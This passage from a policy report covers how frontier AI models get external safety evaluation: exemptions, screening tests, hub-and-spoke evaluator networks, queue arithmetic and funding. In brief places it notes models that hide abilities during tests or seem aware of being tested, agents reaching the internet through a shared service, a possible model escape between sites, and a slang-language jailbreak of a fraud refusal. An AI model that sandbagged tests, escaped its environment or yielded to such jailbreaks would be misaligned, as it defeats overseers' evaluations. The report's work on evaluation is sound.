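- The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

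This exemption works well for a minor update, where a second full evaluation would mostly repeat the first. It works less well when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because no outsider may have evaluated that model. Newer reference models need a full assessment, which should prevent a long chain of exemptions in which each model is slightly more capable than the one before.

Established developers gain most from this exception because the Code assumes that a developer knows its own earlier models well enough to use them as references. A newcomer has no earlier models, and it can't use a competitor's closed model without the weights and everything else needed for a full assessment. An open-weight model might serve as a reference, but only if its developer had also shared enough information about it.

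If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. Six months is a long time for a widely used model to keep an exemption based on a discredited comparison.

The exception for a shortage of evaluators applies when signatories "fail to appoint" a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts" and "promptly notifying identified evaluators". The Code requires signatories to give evaluators adequate access, time and other resources but does not set their pay, so a search could fail because the signatory offered too little. The AI Office would have to see the offer and the replies to tell whether qualified evaluators were scarce or the offer was unattractive.

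A signatory is not exempt from outside evaluation just because it is small. Under the EU's usual definitions, a small or medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Both may send the AI Office less detailed model reports. They may also ask the office for help with outside evaluation, and it "may provide support or resources" but is not obliged to.

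The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment, which covers theft, if the model is "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with published weights, presumably because a thief could download the better one instead. As stronger open-weight models are released, more closed models become exempt.

### Open-weight models and the US cyber review

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told AI companies that the voluntary cyber review under Executive Order 14409 would exclude open-weight models. The review was meant for closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to deal with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The exclusion also covers Chinese open-weight models, The Straits Times reported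 in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Developers therefore cannot read how the government defines "open" or "state-of-the-art". Ramkumar's sources expected disputes over the meaning of "state-of-the-art".

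The White House had no immediate comment on the exclusion, so its reasons have to be inferred from other remarks and from the reporting. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe the administration as wanting to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the AI race to China. They also note that open models did not yet match the best American ones. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete almost immediately.

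Another argument, a practical one, is that the government cannot make Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, take part in a voluntary American review but can download and test any open-weight model after release. By then, however, anyone else can download the model too. If the test found a serious hacking ability, the developer could not recall the copies, and users could remove the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

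Dario Amodei wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells closed models and would benefit if its open competitors had to wait for a test. Jensen Huang defends open models as good for security. He has an opposing commercial interest, since his company, Nvidia, publishes open models and sells chips to people who run them.

How much the exclusion matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and accounts from August 2026 differ. Dahlkamp and colleagues described a clear gap between the best open and closed models. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, wrote that Chinese open models typically lagged but that a recent wave rivalled the top American products, and that the July release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead. Neither source measured the gap in months.

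Even a clear gap between open and closed models only delays the problem. If open models trailed by six months, a hacking skill that reviewers found in a closed model in January would be available in an unreviewed download by July. The delay has some value, because reviewing the closed model would warn the government what to expect and give defenders six months to fix the flaws that such a model could exploit. Both would have less warning as the gap shrank, and Campus Technology similarly wrote that the exclusion would become harder to defend as open models caught up.

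### Exempting small developers

The case for exempting small developers is that much of the work of preparing for an evaluation doesn't depend on the developer's size. Suppose it takes five engineers two months to set up secure access, document the model and answer the evaluator's questions. That would occupy a third of the staff at a 15-person developer, compared with 0.1% at one with 5,000 staff. Charnock and colleagues accept that outside access can strain a developer's staff, though they expect shared standards and a single liaison to reduce the burden. Small companies may also struggle to learn whether a classified review applies to them, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly commented on a draft of the US framework.

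Another argument for lighter requirements is that testing rules will protect the largest companies from newcomers if only those companies can afford to comply. Mitch and colleagues advise matching requirements to risk and capacity, but this doesn't make clear what to require of a 15-person company with a dangerous model, because its risk is high and its capacity is low.

The main objection to exemption by size is that the damage a model can do depends on its abilities and on who can use it, not on its developer's revenue. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation.

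Moonshot, a start-up, reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. If each matched an H100 and all worked on a single training run, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about five months. A start-up with that much computing power and less than $500 million in revenue would have to give California only the short report and incident notices, and Illinois would not require an audit.

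A start-up may need even less computing power if it uses distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of someone else's. This can produce a capable model for much less than the original cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using distillation to improperly extract data from American models.

Being small is therefore a good reason to give a developer simpler paperwork or financial help, but not to exempt it from a test. The EU Code comes closer to this approach than the American laws, although its offer of help is vague. A compromise would exempt a developer only while its revenue is below a named threshold and its models are below a capability threshold.

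### Capability triggers and screening tests

Training computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check that it does. Nobody knows a model's capabilities before it is trained, so developers would have trouble telling in advance whether a capability trigger will apply to them.

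A threshold based on computing power can miss distilled models and models trained with efficient methods. It may also miss a company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model, since SB 53 seems to count only the computing power the developer itself used. And it can cover an inefficient model that poses little danger, in which case the developer has to pay for compliance or argue for an exemption.

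A capability trigger is tied more closely to the danger, but which models it covers depends on how the rule defines the capability. The US cyber review covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but not hack. It also reportedly applies to models with "state-of-the-art" ability, a standard that rises as models improve. When a new model doubles the best score, last year's leader no longer qualifies, even though it can break into the same systems as before. A fixed standard, such as the ability to complete a specified kind of attack without help, would continue to cover the older model. Regulators could relax that standard once defenders had fixed the weaknesses involved.

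Applying a capability trigger requires measuring the capability, and a short screening test is a cheap way to do that. The benchmarks in the EU Code's exception already work rather like such a test. Suppose 100 models need checking in a year and five are dangerous. A screen that catches four of the five and wrongly flags ten of the other 95 would send 14 models for a full evaluation. This would avoid 86 full evaluations but miss one dangerous model.

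A short screening test can miss a dangerous ability by chance. A model that can complete 10% of a class of attacks, for example, will fail every task in a 20-task test about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). More tasks would reduce that error, but they would not help if the model hides its ability, the evaluator prompts it badly, or none of the tasks covers the danger. An open-weight model needs a more thorough test than a closed one, because its users can fine-tune it and give it tools that the developer never tried. The screener would have to try some of these changes too, which makes the test longer and more expensive.

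To estimate how often a screen misses dangerous abilities, the body in charge needs to check models that passed as well as those that were flagged. It could send a few of the passing models for a full evaluation, chosen at random so that developers could not predict which. If these evaluations kept finding dangerous abilities, the screen would need to be stricter.

A model that passes could still face some outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a new model that poses little systemic risk. They would reserve grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for even larger ones. Black-box tests can miss rare abilities, so a developer should not qualify for the lightest test only because an earlier light test found nothing.

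The triggers work better in sequence than alone. Training computation could determine which developers have to run a screen. Developers of distilled models and fine-tuned versions of powerful open models would have to run one regardless of how much computation they used. The result of the screen would then determine how deep the outside evaluation goes.

### An exemption that expires

A regulator could exempt developers until there are enough evaluators. The simplest version has a fixed end date. The AI Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. But there may still be too few evaluators when the exemption ends, as happened with medical devices.

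A regulator could instead tie the end of the exemption to waiting times. In the earlier example, an evaluator with one team took an average of three weeks per test. If developers need 30 tests a year, two such teams would each get 15 requests, and the average wait would be about 19 weeks. With three teams, each would get ten requests, and the average wait would fall to about four weeks. The regulator could announce that the exemption will end 90 days after the average wait has stayed below six weeks for two quarters in a row.

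It would need to measure the wait separately for each risk, since there might be plenty of evaluators for hacking and almost none for biology. It should also count only tests of adequate length. Otherwise evaluators could end the exemption by rushing, and developers would then have to pay for tests too short to find much.

An expiry rule based on waiting times also needs a final date, announced years ahead, so that evaluators can expect customers. Evaluators will not hire many people until developers have to use them, and exempt developers have little reason to encourage the hiring. If the shortage of evaluators continued past that date, government institutes could test the models that did worst on the screen, and the regulator could extend the exemption for the rest.

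In the meantime, the regulator could still require exempt developers to run the screening test, submit the results and keep the tested version available. Once an evaluator was free, it would examine the models released under the exemption, starting with those that scored highest on dangerous abilities. The EU Code's six-month limit for completing skipped steps is a precedent, though a regulator might set a shorter limit for a highly capable model.

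Allowing release before testing only works if the developer can still act on a bad result. A company that hosts its own model can add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. For models that the screen flags, the exemption should therefore cover hosted access only. A start-up could sell access to its model while it waited for an evaluator, and publish the weights after the test.

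## Hub-and-spoke networks for distant developers

A start-up may need a full evaluation that no evaluator in its country can do. In a hub-and-spoke network, small sites near the developers do the simpler work and a central site does the most demanding tests. No US or EU rule requires such a network for frontier models. India has announced a network it calls hub-and-spoke, and the US government and the EU run similar networks, but using the design to serve small, distant developers is still a proposal.

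### Dividing the work

A sensible rule is to give the hub any task where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as handling model weights, which can't be recalled once stolen. Spokes can run remote tests, since a botched test can be repeated.

| Task | Where | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that need a copy of unreleased weights | Hub | Few sites can protect the copy |
| Tests with classified questions | Hub | Staff need clearances and a secure building |
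| Hacking tests with live internet access | Hub | Someone must watch every run and be able to stop it |
| Remote tests with ordinary content | Spoke | They need a login, a sealed test environment and competent staff |
| Tests in local languages | Spoke | Judges need to know the language and the society |
| Preparation for a hub test | Spoke | Faults are cheaper to fix before the hub's team starts |
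| Retests after a small change | Spoke | The hub has already set the method |

The hub and the spokes could divide the biology tests. A spoke can check whether a model can troubleshoot an ordinary experiment, while the hub keeps the questions that would themselves teach someone something dangerous.

Spokes have an advantage in language work. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the Indian company AiEnsured told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that tests for India would need to account for regional accents, caste, religion and socioeconomic differences as well as language. A hub abroad could hire a Telugu speaker, but it would struggle to employ enough people to cover all these factors for every country it serves.

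*Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026) reports that India's national computer emergency team set up test environments for models with 60 to 70% of the capability of the best ones. A senior official called this a dry run for when India gets access to the stronger models. The team is looking for weaknesses in India's defences, not evaluating models for their developers, but a spoke could also practise on weaker models before a difficult test.

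### Three existing networks

Of the three networks, only India's is called hub and spoke. IndiaAI announced in *India Takes the Lead* (January 2025) that universities, research institutes and companies would join a central IndiaAI Safety Institute and take up projects for it. In a call for partners open until July 2025, IndiaAI asked each partner to set up a "cell" as part of the institute's decentralised capacity. The institute would assign work to the cells according to their expertise.

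Besides testing, the cells are supposed to develop benchmarks, tools and guidelines suited to India, and the institute also plans to run training. Before the launch, Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, recommended a hub-and-spoke network with spokes that represented groups such as start-ups, universities and civil society. Such spokes are useful for consultation, but they might not have anywhere to run a test.

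By October 2026, 13 projects were in place but the government had not yet formally set up the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Rudra Chaudhuri, a policy researcher, wrote in Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that the ministry had advertised for a director in May and that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing models released to Indian users. So India has the beginnings of some spokes but no working hub, and it may soon need one. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, has built a model with 105 billion parameters and is working towards one with a trillion, with government support (Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). Size alone would not make that a frontier model, but someone should still test its capabilities.

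The American network is much closer to frontier testing. The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce began in November 2024 with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members develop tests and jointly assess risks in areas such as nuclear security, biology and hacking. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI this autumn, leads the taskforce. The Department of Energy brought in ten national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge.

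TRAINS partly reverses the usual division of work between the hub and the outer sites. Lawrence Livermore and Sandia help design US nuclear weapons, so they are better equipped than CAISI, the hub, for the most secret nuclear tests. The outer sites are organized by subject rather than by proximity to developers. This suits national security work, but a start-up that needed tests for several risks would depend on CAISI to bring the right laboratories together.

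CAISI's known partners are also large companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners in May 2026. It also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from across government can take part in these tests, and the agreements allow classified testing.

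Some of CAISI's preparation happens outside government. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, under its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company also ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. A spoke with good chemists could do similar work if it kept the questions from developers who might train on them.

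The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities serve small companies best, but they test AI products and robots rather than frontier models. Their four networks, for farming, health care, manufacturing, and cities, help companies take products that have worked in the laboratory and test them in realistic conditions, such as a hospital or a farm (European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*). The networks have sites in 16 member states (European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*).

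These networks call their sites "nodes" and "satellites". TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a copy of the Commission's guidance, describes a few large nodes with a full range of services, connected to smaller satellites that offer particular local conditions. This is a hub-and-spoke design with several hubs. The health network has 52 partners in nine countries (TEF-Health). The network for cities has three "super nodes" and smaller sites across 11 countries, according to Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities*.

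A frontier network could copy much of how they treat customers. Each sector has a single online entry point that directs companies to the right node, and every node must offer both remote and physical access. Companies can use a node in another country on the same terms as local companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises do not pay for the services, though they usually cover their own travel.

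The European Commission's (2026) amended work programme for 2025 to 2027 includes upgrades that would let existing testing facilities validate generative AI applications. The facilities would then resemble Singapore's accredited testers, who check chatbots and similar products, more than METR or CAISI.

No published account describes any of the three networks testing a frontier model at the request of a developer with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in California and Illinois. CAISI has not published a full list of its evaluations, so it may have run such a test without announcing it.

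The UK AI Security Institute may be the nearest thing to an international hub, although it belongs to none of these networks. According to CEPA, a think tank, it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Mythos, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. A Google policy fellow wrote the CEPA article, and Google is one of the developers that give the institute early access, so the article's praise deserves some caution. Inspect, the open-source testing platform through which the institute shares its methods, is more useful to spokes because anyone can run it.

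### A developer in Nairobi

A hypothetical developer in Nairobi has 40 staff and revenue of $15 million. Its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold in California and Illinois, and it would also count as a small or medium-sized enterprise in the EU. It has used rented chips in another country to train a model that writes and runs software for banks. The nearest spoke is at a local university and the hub is in London.

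In the first week, the spoke connects to the model remotely and runs a short screen. The model solves 19 of 60 hacking tasks. The network refers any model that solves 12 or more, so the spoke books a hub test for hacking that day. The model's biology score is no higher than that of models anyone can already download, so the spoke tells the developer that the model does not need a hub test for biology.

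While the developer waits for the hub, the spoke spends two weeks on its own tests. It finds that the model refuses to write a fraudulent text message in English or Kiswahili but agrees when asked in Sheng, a Nairobi slang that mixes the two. The developer trains the model to refuse, and the spoke repeats the test. The developer then has to stop changing the model so that the hub tests the version the spoke retested.

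The spoke then prepares the referral by sending the hub a hash of the weights, the settings and tools it used, and the transcripts of the hacking tasks. It also confirms that the developer can serve a version without safeguards and that the connection stays up under heavy use. Most importantly, it reports that it could not determine whether the model can carry a whole attack through a company's network without help.

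The hub can probably answer that remotely. Its team builds an imitation company network in London, connects the model to it and spends three weeks on the test. The developer needs one engineer on call to keep the model running and cut it off if something goes wrong.

If the transcripts suggest the model knows it is being tested, however, the hub may want to examine the model's internals. It could send two people to Nairobi for a week, but the weights are on rented machines elsewhere, so the main benefit would be talking to the engineers who trained the model. The developer could instead send an encrypted copy of the weights to London. A large developer would hesitate, but for a company of 40 people this may add little risk, because a government hub probably protects weights better than the company does.

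After testing, the developer gets one report, in which the hub signs the hacking results and the spoke signs the language and safeguard results. Each part includes the exact model version, the settings and any limits on access. If the hub has found a serious hacking ability, the developer might add a filter and ask the spoke to retest the model. The hub could take the attacks that worked, replace their dangerous content with harmless requests that the filter should also block, and give them to the spoke. The spoke could then test the filter without holding dangerous hacking instructions.

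### The gain from sharing a queue

The Nairobi developer's longest delay is likely to be the wait for a hub team. Suppose four teams are each busy 90% of the time with tests that last three weeks on average. If each team has its own queue, the average wait is 27 weeks, as in the earlier example of a single team. If all four take the next request from one shared queue, the average wait falls to about 6 weeks without extra staff.

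The second figure comes from Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges. Four teams that are busy 90% of the time can handle 1.2 requests a week. Multiplying 1.2 by the three weeks each test takes gives the load, a = 3.6, which is the average number of teams at work. With u = 0.9 as the share of time in use, the chance that a new request finds all four teams busy is:

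chance of waiting = B / (1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + B), where B = (a⁴/24) / (1 − u)

Here B is about 70 and the other terms add up to 18.9, so the chance is 70 / 88.9, or about 79%. The average wait, counting requests that start at once as zero, is:

average wait = chance of waiting × average test length / (4 × (1 − u))

This gives 0.79 × 3 / 0.4, or 5.9 weeks.

Most of the gain comes from clearing backlogs faster. When all four teams are busy, they finish 1.33 tests a week while 1.2 new requests arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 0.13 requests a week. One team with its own queue clears its backlog at a quarter of that rate. A request that has to wait therefore waits 7.5 weeks on average in the shared queue, compared with 30 weeks in a separate one. With separate queues, one team can also sit idle while another has five developers waiting.

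The Nairobi developer would get its report after about 11 weeks: one for screening, six of waiting while the spoke runs its tests, three at the hub and one for writing up. With separate queues, it would take about 32 weeks.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that test lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short tests and a few very long ones), that teams take requests in the order they arrive, and that nobody gives up waiting. As with a single team, bursts of requests would lengthen the waits and more uniform tests would shorten them.

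The least realistic assumption is that any team can run any test. If two teams tested only for hacking and two only for biology, with equal demand for each, the average wait would be about 13 weeks. That is still half the wait for separate teams, but a network would shorten it further by training people to cover a second subject.

Sharing also fails if it creates much extra work, because the teams have little spare time. If handing over files and agreeing on methods made each test 10% longer, the teams would be busy 99% of the time and the average wait would rise above 80 weeks, far longer than if they had never shared.

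By the same arithmetic, preparation at the spokes could greatly shorten the wait. If finding broken tasks and bad connections beforehand saved the hub half a week per test, the hub's teams would be busy 75% of the time and the average wait would fall from six weeks to about nine days.

### What could go wrong

A hub can find it hard to spot a poor spoke. If the spoke's staff prompt models badly, the models will score low on the screen and the spoke will refer none of them. The hub will then see no sign that developers in that region build anything but harmless models. The EU's network of facilities leaves quality to its members. The Commission's guidance welcomed expertise in ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, but left each group of sites to show that its methods could be trusted.

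To guard against this, someone from the hub should watch each spoke's first few tests, in person or over a shared screen. After that, the hub could occasionally send a model whose abilities it already knows, as if it came from an ordinary customer. It should also screen a few of the models that each spoke passed. Checking a random tenth of a spoke's work would not be enough, since a spoke that handles ten models a year would face only one check.

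A network also gives thieves more places to break into. If each of ten spokes had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 18%. That risk would be alarming if every spoke held copies of unreleased models and the hub's test questions, but tolerable if a thief could get only one expiring login and the transcripts of one test.

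Spokes should therefore hold no unreleased weights, no classified material and none of the hub's most dangerous questions. The developer should limit how much each spoke's login can query the model, so that a thief cannot quickly collect enough answers to train an imitation. The sites also should not share internal software that can access their test machines. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a shared internal service, and a model that escaped at one spoke could use a similar connection to reach the others.

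Large developers could take up most of the hub's time even if nobody intends to favour them. They release more models, and governments worry about them most. A hub that depends on voluntary access also has reason to keep those companies happy.

Giving small developers priority would work better than reserving slots for them each year, because a reserved slot is wasted if no small developer needs it that month. Suppose developers with revenue below $500 million send a tenth of the requests, and a free team always takes theirs first. On the assumptions used above, they would wait less than a week on average, while everyone else would wait about 6.5 weeks instead of 5.9. The extra four days would matter little to a large company. The revenue test should include parent companies, as California's does, or a large developer could get priority by submitting its models through a subsidiary.

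The hardest problem is dependence on one country. Indian agencies that had access to Mythos lost it in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Aryan reported that in mid-July, nearly two weeks after the controls ended, India was still negotiating to regain access.

An order of that kind would not stop the hub from testing the Nairobi developer's model, because the developer owns it, but it might stop the hub from using an American model to mark the results. A hub outside the United States should keep an open-weight model ready for that job and compare its marks with those of human judges beforehand.

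A hub can also weaken without any order. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to the White House. Foreign developers that relied on CAISI could do nothing about any of this.

Chaudhuri proposes that India quickly build its own institute. That would give India more control, but it would take time. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that recent US government research centres took about 18 months to set up after they were first announced. If every country built a hub that served only its own developers, the network would also lose much of the benefit of a shared queue. The average wait would be about 13 weeks with two separate hubs of two teams each, compared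 with 6 weeks if all four teams shared one queue.

It would be better for at least two hubs in different countries to share a queue in normal times, using the same methods and accepting each other's results. Each hub would need to be able to operate without the other. If one of two equal hubs closed or lost access to models, the other would receive nearly twice as much work as it could do, so the hubs and spokes should agree beforehand which tests to postpone. The models that scored highest on the screen should keep their places in the queue, and spokes could take over more of the retests until the second hub resumed testing.

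## Who pays for testing

The Nairobi developer's test would occupy a hub team for three weeks, and someone has to pay the team for that time and for the weeks it spends waiting for work. No US or EU rule in force creates a fund for testing frontier models. Illinois will require large developers to hire their own auditors from 2028, and California's SB 813 bans payment tied to results. Otherwise, evaluators rely on private contracts, donations, some public money and free use of the developers' models. A levy on all developers to fund frontier testing has only been proposed, although other industries have pooled money for inspections.

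| Who pays | Effect on the evaluator's independence | Effect on a small developer's access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested | Weak, because a critical report may cost the evaluator its next contract | Poor, because the fee takes a larger share of a small company's revenue |
| All developers, through a levy | Stronger, if the developers do not control how the fund spends the money | Good, if the levy rises with revenue and any developer can use the fund |
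| Government | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Free, but officials decide which models matter |
| Philanthropy | Strong, if the donors have no stake in a developer | Free, but donors mostly care about the most capable models |
| Investors | Depends on who the customers are and what else the investors own | Limited to tests that a small developer can afford |

### Money and credits from the developer

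OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or API credits, though some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Payment never depends on the results, so an evaluator that criticises OpenAI keeps its fee for the current test but could still lose the next contract. Published extracts from OpenAI's contracts at that time required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, so even those who declined payment needed its consent.

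Financial auditors have faced the same conflict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists draws a comparison with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling bonds could in effect shop around for the rating they wanted.

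An evaluator that refuses payment still has a reason to avoid upsetting developers, because it needs their permission to test unreleased models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious because they hope the companies will invite them back.

METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. CNBC reported that it took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment of the Hugging Face attack. But METR uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it evaluates. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that the free computing and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

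A theft gives some idea of how much these credits are worth. In the spring of 2026, someone stole a METR login and used about $600,000 of free credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR had trouble telling the thief's activity from its own because its researchers routinely use models heavily.

AVERI, the nonprofit that tested Google's model in an enclave, has a similar policy. It took no compensation for that work and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but accepts API credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

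Credits create less of a conflict of interest than cash because they can't be used to pay salaries. They still matter to an evaluator that needs hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing for one investigation. A law could reduce the conflict by giving approved evaluators a right to free access, so they wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only legal mandates would change this.

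### Donors and governments

Philanthropy has greatly increased METR's funding. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project on dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for work at METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. In August 2026, METR announced that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on risk assessments, incident investigations and studies of what models can do by themselves, among other projects.

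The $71 million is nearly five times CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year, although the commitments may cover several years. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. At $350,000 per person per year, the Institute for Progress's estimate for CAISI, 50 staff would cost $17.5 million a year, and the $71 million would last about four years.

METR is constrained by hiring as well as money. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). Barnes has also written that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it has to compete with those companies for staff. Another large donation would therefore take a while to produce more tests.

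Donors have done little for small developers. Between January and early November 2026, every single-company assessment that METR listed on its blog was of Anthropic or OpenAI. This focus is reasonable for a charity trying to prevent catastrophes, because the most capable models probably pose the greatest risk. But a start-up can't expect a free evaluation from METR just because METR is a nonprofit.

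Public bodies also fund some private evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and the European AI Office pays METR a small amount for technical advice on loss-of-control risks. A government that pays an outside evaluator gets expertise it would struggle to hire, and the evaluator gets income that no developer can cut off. But the evaluator may then hesitate to criticise the government's own tests. Having several public and private funders would be safer than having one, since the evaluator could keep operating if it lost any one of them.

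### Investors

The company Vals AI builds private benchmarks for professional work, such as law and banking. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026), its chief executive, announced in August that investors had put in $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, that revenue had grown to eight times the 2025 total, and that the number of customers had doubled.

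Businesses use Vals's results to decide which models to buy, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite them when they release a model. Buyers who pay for a comparison want it to be accurate, so Vals depends less on pleasing developers. The venture capital firm a16z, which led the investment, argues in *Investing in Vals* that every market eventually needs an independent scorekeeper. But a16z has also invested in model developers, including Mistral, that could gain or lose from the scores.

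Customers mostly pay for tests of how useful a model is. A bank will pay to learn which model reads contracts best, but it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a virus. Vals has added a cybersecurity benchmark and an index of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. It developed the index with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. It is not yet clear whether customers will pay for tests like these.

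A developer can also buy an investor-owned evaluator. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to a developer has a reason not to embarrass that developer. An accreditor could require evaluators to disclose takeover talks and to stop assessing the prospective buyer while the talks continue.

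### Pooling the money

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to fund evaluators through a common pool. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, but said in its September announcement that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported.

Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began with a voluntary pool. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An association that also insures boilers has an incentive to inspect them carefully, because it loses money when its inspectors miss a fault. A pool of AI developers would lack that incentive unless it also had to pay for the resulting harm, much of which would fall on people outside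 the pool.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues take as a model for overseeing AI auditors, charges listed companies a compulsory levy based on their market value, and the smallest pay nothing. The levy pays for the board's inspections of auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar levy on AI developers could pay for accreditation and repeat checks, but the conflict of interest in the testing itself would remain unless the levy paid for the tests too.

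The fund's managers would need to be independent of its largest contributors. If three developers provided most of the money and sat on the board, they could keep a demanding evaluator from getting work without any of them refusing it access. A levy set by law, with a budget that a public body approves, is harder to manipulate than a voluntary pool whose members can leave after a bad report.

### The Gujarat experiment

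The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Under the old system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who reported the plant's emissions to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative.

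Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff returned to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's readings.
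- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The repeat measurements showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the emissions limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

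The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with how widely emissions varied between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from a regulator with accurate information. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed.

### What could carry over to AI testing

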